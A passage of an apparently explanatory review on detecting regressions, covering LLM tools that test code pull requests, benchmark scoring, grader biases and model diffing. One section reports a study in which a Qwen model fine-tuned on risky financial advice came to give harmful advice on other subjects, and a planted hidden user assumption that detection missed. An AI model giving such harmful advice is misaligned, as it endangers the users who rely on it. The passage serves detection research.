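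Of the 15 false alarms that remained, eight came from unrealistic inputs, such as mock data that no user would pass to the function. Only three came from wrong checks. In two of those, the model had correctly identified what the developer wanted but judged it wrong, once over how to print an empty set. So most of PatchGuru's remaining false alarms come from the tests, and a better reading of the pull request would not remove them.

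Le-Cong and colleagues also ran Testora on the 400 pull requests, using GPT-5-mini. Seven of its 22 warnings (32%) were correct, compared with 55% on Pradel's labelled differences with an older model. Precision could have dropped because regressions were rarer. If a warning still multiplied the odds of a regression by 7, a precision of 32% would correspond to a base rate of about 6%, compared with 15% in the labelled set.

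One tool found 24 bugs and the other found 7, with only two in common, for a total of 29. If the tools missed bugs independently of each other, the estimated total would be 24 × 7 / 2 = 84 bugs. That estimate is too high for the bugs either tool could have caught, because PatchGuru also looks for changes that don't do what they were meant to do, and Testora doesn't. Still, if each tool had found most of the bugs, the two would have had far more in common.

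OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent with a review command, also reviewed the same pull requests. On the 24 in which PatchGuru had found something, Codex with GPT-5-mini raised 23 warnings, of which 12 were correct, a precision of 52%. On 40 others chosen at random, the same model and command also raised 23 warnings, of which 2 were correct, a precision of 9%.

### ORION's written list of behaviours

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION, a tool that produces a plain-language list of expected behaviours as a step between the pull request and the tests. A model first summarises the pull request's purpose and compatibility promises. A conventional program finds the changed functions and notes risky patterns, such as a removed parameter or a new default value. For each function, the model then lists which behaviours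 must stay the same and which should change.

Each test is based on a particular entry in this list, so ORION can identify entries without a test and have the model write more. It allows 24 tests at first and up to 40 in the later round. ORION runs the tests on both versions and applies fixed rules to the clear cases. For example, identical results count as clean, and a new version that takes at least twice as long counts as a regression unless the author intended the trade-off or the test environment caused the delay.

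For the unclear cases, ORION has a model answer five yes-or-no questions. Testora gives a change several ways to be dismissed, but ORION flags a test if there is a visible difference and the answer to any of the other four questions is "yes". Those questions cover an unexpected failure, an exception or an output that breaks a preserved behaviour, and an unintended slowdown. One flagged test is enough to flag the whole pull request. With 60 tests and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, ORION would flag 45% of clean pull requests if the errors were independent. They aren't, but the rule still raises both recall and false alarms.

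### How RegBench-Py was put together

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark of 154 pull requests from 65 Python code repositories. Half of them introduced a regression.

A search for closed issues that developers had labelled as regressions found 2,465. In 186 of these, somebody had named the pull request responsible, in words such as "introduced by". Removing cases where the developer only guessed or suspected the cause left 101. Another 24 would no longer build, and two researchers confirmed the remaining 77.

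For the clean half, the researchers looked for merged pull requests whose lines no bug fix had touched for a year. They drew 77 at random, and two of the researchers checked each one. The pair agreed on 75 and settled the other two by discussion.

The labels are careful and rest on what developers said and did, but the way they were made affects the scores. The dataset's regressions are all ones that someone noticed, traced to a single pull request and described without hedging, so subtle ones are probably rare. "Clean" means only that nobody has found a problem yet. Testora and PatchGuru both found unnoticed bugs in merged code, so some of the false alarms could be real. Regressions are also far more common in this dataset than in ordinary development.

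### The scores

The hits, false alarms and accuracies below are calculated from the precision and recall that Fu and colleagues report, with 77 pull requests in each half. Direct prompting means giving a model a pull request's title, description, edits and comments and asking for a verdict. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same material.

| Method and model | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
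|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 59.0% | 63.6% | 0.613 | 59.7% |
| ORION, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 29 | 58.6% | 53.2% | 0.558 | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 71.1% | 41.6% | 0.525 | 62.3% |
| Direct prompting, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 11 | 63.3% | 24.7% | 0.355 | 55.2% |
| Testora, DeepSeek V3.2 | 18 | 16 | 52.9% | 23.4% | 0.324 | 51.3% |
| Testora, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 18 | 48.6% | 22.1% | 0.304 | 49.4% |
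| Direct prompting, DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 5 | 73.7% | 18.2% | 0.292 | 55.8% |
| Codex, a GPT-5-series model | 14 | 10 | 58.3% | 18.2% | 0.277 | 52.6% |
| Flagging everything | 77 | 77 | 50.0% | 100% | 0.667 | 50.0% |

Fu and colleagues rank the methods by F1, which puts ORION first at 0.6125. But flagging every pull request would score 0.667, because half the cases are regressions and F1 doesn't count harmless changes that are correctly passed. Ranking by F1 therefore favours methods that flag freely on this test. Claude Code is ahead on accuracy, with 96 correct labels to ORION's 92. It missed 17 more regressions than ORION but raised 21 fewer false alarms.

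Neither ranking is firm. Fu and colleagues ran ORION with DeepSeek three times, and the standard deviation was 0.040 for precision, 0.057 for recall and 0.048 for F1. The table uses the first run, not the best. By chance, a change of one standard deviation in recall would add or remove about four caught regressions, which is also the number of labels that separate ORION from Claude Code.

False alarms would matter more at realistic base rates. If one pull request in twenty contained a regression, the rates in the table would give a precision of about 11% for Claude Code and 7% for ORION.

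Testora did badly here, flagging clean pull requests about as often as bad ones. Fu and colleagues had run the full benchmark with Testora's filters switched off. Those filters exclude large and complicated changes, so they repeated the comparison on the 94 pull requests that the filters allow. With DeepSeek, Testora caught 6 of 41 regressions and flagged 14 of 53 clean changes, which is worse than guessing. Unlike Pradel's labelled test, this one required Testora to find the differences as well as label them.

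PatchGuru could be compared with ORION on only 33 pull requests, because it requires a change to exactly one function and some of its runs failed. With DeepSeek, each tool caught 2 of the 12 regressions in this group. If ORION's counts come from the same run as its main result, then outside this group it caught 47 of 65 regressions and flagged half of the clean changes, compared with 6 of 21 clean changes within the group. Larger pull requests give ORION more functions to test and more chances to flag something. Regressions and clean changes were typically similar in size, but the largest pull requests were mostly regressions. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that size may influence the results.

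They conclude that ORION suits a role in which it cannot block a change and developers review what it finds.

### Correct labels for the wrong reason

A pull request counts as a hit if it contains a regression and the tool flags it, even if the tool flags it for a different problem. Two of the authors therefore compared ORION's evidence for its 49 hits with the bugs that developers had reported. In 38 cases, both agreed that the evidence was at least partly related to the reported bug. In the other 11, the evidence did not clearly concern that bug.

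These 11 are about what one should expect from a tool that flags so many changes. ORION flagged 44% of clean pull requests, which had no known bugs. At that rate, it would flag about 17 of the remaining 39 regressions by chance. Some of the 11 may be real bugs that nobody reported, but chance alone could explain all of them.

The other methods did worse on the same check. The evidence matched in 6 of Testora's 18 hits, 7 of direct prompting's 14 and 9 of Codex's 14. Counting only matched hits lowers ORION's recall from 64% to 49% and Testora's from 23% to 8%.

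ORION's showcase example may have the same flaw. A pull request for yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, was meant to skip broken Vimeo links in posts on the site Patreon. It added a test of whether each link works, but supplied the address in an encoded form that the test could not read. The test always failed, so working videos stopped downloading. ORION's list of preserved behaviours included the one that broke, "Posts with working vimeo embeds should extract successfully as before".

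The resulting test passed on the old version and crashed on the new one, and ORION flagged the change. But the reported error was that an object needed for web requests did not exist. That looks like an incomplete test set-up rather than a check that ran and wrongly returned "no". The test would probably crash on any new version that made an extra web request, even if it did so correctly.

When a classifier flags the right pull request for the wrong reason, the warning still has some use for triage, because a person will at least open that pull request. But if the reviewer checks the evidence, finds that it is an artefact of the test and dismisses the warning, they will still miss the regression. Where the label alone decides what happens to a pull request, the wrong reason doesn't change that outcome, but it does make the measured recall a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on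 later pull requests.

### Most of the gain comes from the tests

Fu and colleagues removed parts of ORION one at a time and ran each version on the benchmark with DeepSeek. The counts are again calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Hits | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORION | 49 | 34 | 0.613 |
| Final verdict without the stated purpose or the list | 47 | 33 | 0.599 |
| List written without the program analysis | 48 | 45 | 0.565 |
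| No extra tests for uncovered entries | 37 | 31 | 0.510 |
| Tests written directly from the edits | 20 | 25 | 0.328 |

Writing tests directly from the edits reduces the number of hits from 49 to 20. Hiding the purpose of the pull request from the model that gives the final verdict removes two hits and one false alarm, a change well within the variation between runs.

This is surprising for a task that seems to depend on knowing what a change was meant to do. The tests probably already reflect that intention. If a test written to confirm that working videos still download passes before the change and fails after it, a model can suspect a regression without a description of the pull request. PatchGuru shows a similar pattern. Without the step that broadens its checks and adds inputs, it found 12 bugs instead of 24, while precision rose only from 62% to 67%.

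Models also struggle to find bugs when there is no code change to examine. *TestExplora*, a benchmark of 2,389 tasks from 482 code repositories, requires a model to discover a bug by comparing code with its documentation. The model succeeds if it writes a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The best score for a model on its own was 16%. GPT-5-mini working as an agent reached 17%, and about 30% with five attempts.

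The author's intentions still help explain the false alarms. Fu and colleagues found that 18 of ORION's 22 flags were correct when only behaviours that were supposed to change were involved. When preserved behaviours were involved, alone or together with intended changes, 31 of 61 were correct. ORION is therefore fairly reliable when it reports that a change fails to do what its author promised, but only about half of its flags are correct when it reports that something else has broken. Finding such breakage is the core of regression testing, and it requires the model to predict which side effects the author would have accepted.

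### 44% on the benchmark, 2% in the field

Fu and colleagues also ran ORION on 1,459 pull requests merged since June 2025 in Keras, FastAPI, NetworkX and SymPy. It raised 28 warnings, nine of them about behaviour that later changes had removed. Of the other 19, nine pointed to credible bugs that nobody had reported, and maintainers have confirmed eight of these bugs.

That result is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the benchmark. At the benchmark's false-alarm rate of 44%, ORION should have raised more than 600 warnings even if none of the pull requests contained a regression. Fu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

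The size of the changes can explain some of it. Many recent pull requests are presumably small, and ORION flags small changes less often. But it flagged 6 of the 21 clean single-function changes in the benchmark, and at that rate it would have issued about 400 warnings.

Tests that never run properly could account for more. ORION ignores failures caused by missing packages or a broken environment, and labels a pull request "clean" if it has only such failures. All the regressions in the benchmark come from versions that the researchers had managed to build. More than half of the 1,459 pull requests come from Keras, which seems to be difficult to test this way. Testora's tests exposed no difference in any of the 160 Keras pull requests in Pradel's experiment, although Hu and colleagues later found differences in 24 Keras changes that Testora's tests had missed.

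The benchmark's clean changes may also be unusually easy to flag. Testora flagged at least a fifth of them, but only about 5% of the 400 pull requests in the PatchGuru study. Testora used different models in the two tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that part of the gap is unrelated to ORION. Someone may also have merged or screened the warnings before counting them, though the paper describes no such step.

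The explanation matters because when tests don't run, ORION raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer regressions. If its recall in the field were still 64%, its nine real finds would imply about 14 regressions in 1,459 pull requests, or 1%. Le-Cong and colleagues found faults in the code of at least 4% of their pull requests, though they used a broader definition and mostly different projects. ORION's recall in the field therefore seems more likely to have been well below 64%. Checking a few hundred of the 1,431 pull requests that ORION passed would help settle the question, but Fu and colleagues inspected only the warnings.

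### The age of the models

None of the models in these tests is among the strongest available in late 2026, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 5. Pradel tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. The PatchGuru and DiffTestGen studies mainly used GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025. Le-Cong and colleagues say they tested no other model because their funding was limited. ORION used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025.

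Newer models may well do better. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 had no list of behaviours, yet it matched ORION's accuracy with fewer than half the false alarms and beat Codex on both hits and precision. Fu and colleagues did not run ORION with Sonnet 5, so we don't know whether combining the better tests with the better model would improve results further.

However, some of the newer model's advantage could come from memorization. The regressions in RegBench-Py are public, and developers have identified online which pull request caused each one. The training data of any model trained after that may include the answers. Fu and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out for any of the models, and the risk grows with each new one. The previously unreported bugs in the field tests are safer evidence, because no reports of them existed when the models were trained. In those tests, ORION found 9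 such bugs in 1,459 pull requests, and PatchGuru found 12 in 400.

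## Tests on changes in a language model's outputs

To compare two versions of a chatbot, testers often show a grader both versions' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. If the new version wins clearly fewer than half of the comparisons, it may have got worse, but the grader's biases can produce the same result.

### Biases that imitate or hide a regression

Position bias is a grader's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Testers measure it by showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position instead of the same answer.

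Suppose a grader always picks the first answer when two answers tie. On 100 prompts, the new version is better on 40, the old version is better on 30, and the other 30 are ties. If the old answer always comes first, the old version wins 60 to 40, and a real improvement looks like a regression. If the new version were instead better on 30 prompts and worse on 40, always putting its answer first would make it win 60 to 40 and hide the regression.

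Choosing the order at random, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) do in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gives 55 to 45 on average, the true lead of 10. Individual verdicts can still be wrong, so a team that wants to know which answers got worse has to have the classifier judge each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. Random ordering also understates the lead if position sometimes outweighs a real difference in quality.

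Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. A tester can pad answers with repetition and see whether the verdicts change, or fit a formula to many verdicts:

ln(odds that the new answer wins) = *a* + *b* × ln(new length / old length)

Here *a* is the grader's preference when both answers are equally long, and *b* is the effect of length. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a new version whose answers are just as good but half as long wins only 41% of comparisons. A developer who deliberately shortened the replies would see a false regression, and a developer whose new version pads its replies could miss a real regression.

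Correcting for length can also hide part of a regression, for example when the new answers are shorter because they leave out a necessary warning.

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text from itself or a related model. To detect it, a tester needs human verdicts on the same pairs, because the grader's own text may win by being better. If people prefer the grader's own model in 50% of pairs and the grader prefers it in 60%, the extra 10 points are evidence of self-preference. An old version that grades its successor may mark down a new style, and a new version that grades itself may overlook what it now does badly. A grader may favour two versions of one model about equally, in which case the bias partly cancels. That is less likely when a company switches to another supplier's model.

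Position is the easiest of these to deal with because the tester controls it. Length and style are part of the answers and often change between versions.

Sometimes a tester can check a model's outputs without a language-model grader. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared the Python code that pairs of models write, using unit tests to check whether it works, static analysis to find faults without running it, and profiling to measure its speed and memory use. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations that its code needed. On two very similar models, ReCatcher was more consistently accurate than language-model graders. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current graders may close that gap, but unit tests aren't biased by an answer's length or position.

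### Agreement with people

A fair test of a grader compares how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, using 60 descriptions of how two models differ. Two of the researchers and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged whether each description matched a trait that the researchers had given one of the models.

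| Pair | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77% | 0.55 |
| First person and grader | 83% | 0.67 |
| Second person and grader | 77% | 0.53 |

The grader and both people agreed on 41 items. The percentages imply that on the other 19, the grader was the odd one out 5 times, the first person 5 times and the second person 9 times. On the 46 items where the two people agreed, the grader gave the same answer 89% of the time.

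By this measure the grader did about as well as a second person, but with 60 items each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so a somewhat worse grader could have had the same results. The two people also disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, so doing as well as a second person was a modest standard. Matching a description to a trait is also a different task from choosing the better of two answers. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested chose the better answer more than 90% of the time.

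A grader that usually agrees with people can still give a misleading comparison between versions. If it agrees with them on 90% of pairs and favours the old version on the rest, it lowers the new version's share of wins by 10 percentage points, which could easily make a modest improvement look like a regression.

### How model diffing works

A count of wins shows that people or graders prefer one version but not what changed. Model diffing tries to find out by automatically describing systematic differences in behaviour. Pope and colleagues do it in four steps:

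1. They group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models under the same settings.
2. They show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model on one topic and ask it to describe how the two sets differ.
3. They give a second model, Qwen3-Next, this description and a single answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing the source, Qwen3-Next rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first model rather than the second.
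4. They keep the description if the ratings separate the two models better than chance would.

The AUC measures how well the ratings separate the two models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

Testing many descriptions creates a risk of false discoveries. If two identical models went through 135 tests at the usual 5% level, about seven descriptions would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that meets

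*p*<sub>(*i*)</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *i* / *M*

and accepts that description and all those before it. On average, this keeps false discoveries to at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions. With 135 tests, a description that passes alone needs a p-value below 0.00037, but the limit relaxes as more of them pass.

A description that passes lets another model tell the two versions apart, but as Pope and colleagues point out, not every clause in it has to be accurate. GPT-5 often combines several differences in tone and content into one description, and some of them may be enough for it to pass.

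### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds known differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or someone who wants power. They ran the test four times for each of 36 personas. They left out the topic that matched the persona, so the method had to detect a Hindu persona, for instance, from answers about subjects such as music or gun rights.

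In all 144 runs, at least one description matched the planted persona. This criterion is lenient because each run had up to 35 descriptions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the matches, had an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each description, 97% of runs would succeed by chance. An error rate that high is possible, since Gemini disagreed with both people on 11% of the items where they agreed with each other.

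On average, 65% of the topics produced a matching description, a stronger result because such errors could explain far fewer matches. The share was 88% when the model played someone who wants to influence the world but only 10% when it played someone opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because it was reluctant to play that role. False matches could account for much of that 10%.

These personas are also large, deliberate changes. An explicit instruction tells the model how to answer every prompt, and Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up clearly in free text. The average AUC of 0.94 reflects how easy the two versions were to tell apart. An accidental regression in a new release may affect only a few kinds of prompt, so success in every run here doesn't show that the method would catch regressions as reliably.

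### Real changes and a near-null case

Pope and colleagues also examined three real changes to Llama models: training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers' own edits to ten facts, and an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed on average, using statements about personality and values, openings of Wikipedia sentences, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

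| Change | Values and personality | Wikipedia openings | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | about 1 of 15 |

The edited model had a side effect that a fixed benchmark missed. Its agreement with the statements about personality and values changed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. But in free text, it often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a theatre director lived when he died.

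The Harry Potter model comes closest to a test with no real difference. None of the 135 descriptions passed on the first set of prompts in any of the three runs, though about seven per run would have been expected to pass by chance without the correction. This is good evidence that the method seldom produces false differences, but the two models did differ on the Wikipedia openings, where the changed model left more blanks and made more factual errors. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a cleaner test for false discoveries.

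The results also depend on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced Qwen3-Next, the average number of accepted descriptions for the edited model fell from 29 to 14. With GPT-5-nano, it was 17. All three graders ranked the changes by size in the same order, so comparing totals is more reliable than trusting any particular list of descriptions. Each description costs about 9 cents to write and test, so running the method with several graders is affordable.

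### A rare difference found and a hidden one missed

Kempf and colleagues instead have Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A program groups similar differences, and the same Gemini model summarises each group. For each of 500 new prompts, the grader then decides which answer shows the described behaviour more strongly, or that neither shows it. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those on which it is stronger in the expected model's answer.

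One test used a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on risky financial advice. Such training makes a model more likely to give harmful advice on other subjects too. The method correctly reported that this version gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. The behaviour appeared on only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), always in the expected model. If it had been equally likely to appear in either model, the chance of all 17 cases appearing in the expected one would be about 1 in 130,000.

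The option to answer "neither" is what makes such a rare behaviour visible. Pope and colleagues' method would probably miss it, because most answers from the two models would look alike. If 3.4% of one model's answers stood out and the ratings of the rest were random, the AUC would be only 0.517. For *N* ratings, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is about

0.5 + *z* / √(3*N*)

where *z* is about 3.4 for a description that passes alone out of 135. Detecting 0.517 would take roughly 13,000 ratings, whereas Pope and colleagues used at most 400 per description. GPT-5 would also see no harmful answer at all in half of its samples of 20.

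Kempf and colleagues' method failed on a different model, a version of Gemma 2 trained to assume that the user is a woman. The method detected shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were all real side effects of the training, but it did not detect the assumption. The assumption does appear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the trained model and the original. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A larger search, which found 513 suitable prompts, gave the same result.

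The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was unreliable on this question as well. Two travel articles about Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but it labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. A better grader would fix that inconsistency, but it could not find a behaviour that the prompts never brought out.

The third test compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to the method, the newer one used more tables. On the new prompts, the grader detected this difference 11.4% of the time. Kempf and colleagues then searched the answers for the characters that mark a table and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with mathematical formulas rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These direct counts are stronger evidence than another verdict from the grader, because Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed the differences and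 tested them, so it could have repeated a mistake. However, this kind of check is harder to use for changes such as an increase in harmful advice, which a program can't count as easily as tables.

### From a list of differences to a verdict

Model diffing tests only the descriptions it produces, so its recall is unknown, like that of a classifier whose dismissed cases nobody checks. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't reveal undetected differences. They also tested a competing method, which compares features inside another language model as that model reads the answers. It missed even a large difference, the drop in Qwen's average answer from 496 to 68 tokens (words or parts of words) after training on risky advice.

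Planting known changes measures recall only for changes like the planted ones. The 36 personas and the hidden assumption about gender give opposite impressions because the personas affected almost every answer and the assumption affected hardly any. A team can improve its chances of finding a change that affects few answers by adding prompts from its own users or on sensitive subjects, but it needs some idea of where to look.

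A complete list of differences would still not show which ones are regressions. More tables may help someone reading a comparison in a chat window, but they are a nuisance in an application that shows plain text, where they appear as rows of vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues found no documentation of the change, so the intent behind it is unknown. In Pope and colleagues' tests, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed most from its original, but many of the differences looked like improvements. For example, it stayed on the subject and rejected harmful requests more often.

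A person therefore has to decide what matters to users and what the developer promised. A language model could apply those standards once someone has written them down, but the tests of model diffing do not measure how well it would.

### Losses behind a rising average

Known answers make it easier to decide what counts as worse, but an average score can still hide losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each model answered every question ten times. The average score rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

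To decide which questions had changed, Cacioli adapted the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error:

index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. By this rule, Llama got worse on 10.3% of the questions and Qwen on 12.7%. In another count in the paper, Llama's figure is 13.5%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, but both improved in the other three subjects.

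The rule is too lenient for some questions because it uses the same standard error for all of them. For Llama, a change of two correct answers in ten is enough to meet the rule. But a question that both versions get right half the time would change by at least two in about half of all tests, just by chance. Cacioli also compared the results with those from randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new", and Qwen's losses were within the range this produced. But swapping the labels on a question turns a loss into a gain of the same size, so this check seems to test the balance between gains and losses more than whether the losses are real.

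The larger changes are less likely to be due to chance. On half of the reliably changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least five for Llama and at least nine for Qwen. Chance would produce a change of five or more on at most about 4% of questions where the model's underlying accuracy stayed the same. If losses are as common among Qwen's largest changes as among all its changes, then Qwen went from almost always right to almost always wrong on about 6% of the questions while its average accuracy rose.

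Many teams run each question only once per version. Cacioli compared single answers with the repeated ones for the Llama pair. The single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 25% of those had not reliably changed. They also missed 42% of the 425 questions that had. These figures depend on the same lenient index, but they suggest that a single run is a poor guide to which questions got worse.

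*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) used single runs, but on more models and tasks. The table shows four of its results, including those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Update | Test | Change in score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29%) |
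| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |

Lucky guesses probably explain many of the losses on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3 got about 32% of the questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest from ten options, about 230 of its 951 correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new version that guessed again would get around 200 of those wrong. Guessing can't explain the Mistral result, because the MATH problems aren't multiple choice. Qwen 2.5 was already right most of the time on GSM8K, and it lost few correct answers after an update.

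### No reliable warning signal

If an easily computed signal could identify the lost answers, people would need to review only those. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text. They measured how well each signal ranks lost answers above other cases, using the same 0.5 to 1 scale as the AUC above.

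On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly. Across all questions, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new answer is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the old one was right, and a team without known answers can't tell either. On harder mathematics and on programming tasks, comparing the two versions' probabilities often added useful information, but the best signal varied between updates. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

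Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. This fixed some regressions but undid some of the new version's improvements. In the three examples they report in detail, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was three programming problems out of 164, and they chose the signal after seeing the results.

These models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, for which the rates of loss may differ. The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their largest models. For now, a team has more reason to rerun important cases several times than to rely on a signal to identify the cases that got worse.

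### Testing by groups of related cases

Muse and colleagues, who look for regressions in groups of similar cases, tested CASPER on four changes to an AI agent that fixes software bugs, using 500 real problems. Two changes replaced the agent's underlying model, and two were its developers' revisions to its prompt. They counted a group as regressed if its failure rate rose at all.

| Change | Problems solved | Groups that got worse |
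|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt revision | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt revision | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the revision that raised the success rate by almost 25 points made results worse in a fifth of the groups. The first revision mainly clarified when and how the agent should submit its work, but the agent's success rate fell by about 6 points. A reviewer who read only that prompt would have had little reason to expect a regression.

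The number of regressed groups is probably higher than the number of meaningful losses. Some groups contain only five problems, and one extra failure is enough for a group to count as regressed. CASPER also forms the groups partly from the old version's results, so that the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed on the problems in each group. A group in which it always succeeded can only stay the same or get worse. If some of those successes were lucky, a second run of the *old* version would also show some regressed groups. Muse and colleagues would need such a run to separate the effect of the change from chance.

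CASPER placed regressed groups near the top of its list more often than a random order did. For that test, Muse and colleagues selected groups so that half had regressed. In the comparison between the two Claude models, 13% of groups had regressed, so a reviewer working down the full list would meet a larger share of harmless groups than in the test.

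## Repeated measurements when the grader itself is replaced

Suppose a team has a grader score its chatbot's answers every week, and the average falls from 7.5 to 7.0. The chatbot may have got worse. Or the company that supplies the grader may have updated it, so that equally good answers now get lower scores. If the old grader scored the old answers and a new version scored the new ones, then

observed change = real change in the answers + shift caused by the new grader

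and the two averages alone can't separate the terms. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy release, or dismiss a real regression as a quirk of the grader.

To isolate the effect of changing the grader, researchers in several studies store a set of outputs, have successive versions of the grader score them with the same prompt, and compare the scores. Any difference comes from the grader, but some of it may be random, since the same version can give a different score on a second try. A careful study therefore also runs each version twice. Finding out whether a new version is better requires human scores for the same outputs.

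### A grader that gave 93% of proposals the same score

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) applied this design to 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings for comparison. They replaced Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. Anyone can download and keep a fixed copy of these models, so Zhang and Yang knew which version produced each score.

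Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a team had used the scores to select the best 30%, switching to this version would have changed 59% of its selection. The new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, a difference its predecessor did not show. The problem was in converting an assessment into a number, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores.

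The real evidence of harm is that 93% of proposals received the same score. The 59% figure is less solid. With 93% tied, at most 7% can score higher, so more than three-quarters of the top 30% depends on the rule for breaking ties. The old version was also noisy. When it scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its selection changed. A later analysis by Zhang and Yang accounts for such reruns and implies a total turnover of about 34% for the Mistral switch, which is no more than the change from rerunning the old version.

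The other two switches went differently. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was much stricter on the proposals reviewers had rated lowest (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on those they had rated highest (by 0.43). Its average changed by only 0.11, so a team watching the average would have seen almost no change.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each problem. If the scores have only shifted, a team can correct for the offset. If the order has changed, the team has to score the old outputs again, because two outputs with the same old score may now have different ones, and a conversion formula would give both the same new score. If the scores have collapsed, the team shouldn't use the new version.

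They also tried the graders on 48 short pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug. Mistral-Small 3.2 did not collapse here, and it separated buggy code from correct code almost as well as before, but the average score it gave rose from 5.04 to 6.83. A team that flags code scoring below 6 would flag much less of it after the switch, including buggy code, even though the code had not changed. The result also means that testing a switch on one kind of material is a poor guide to how it will affect another.

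### Essay scores that moved by up to 133 points

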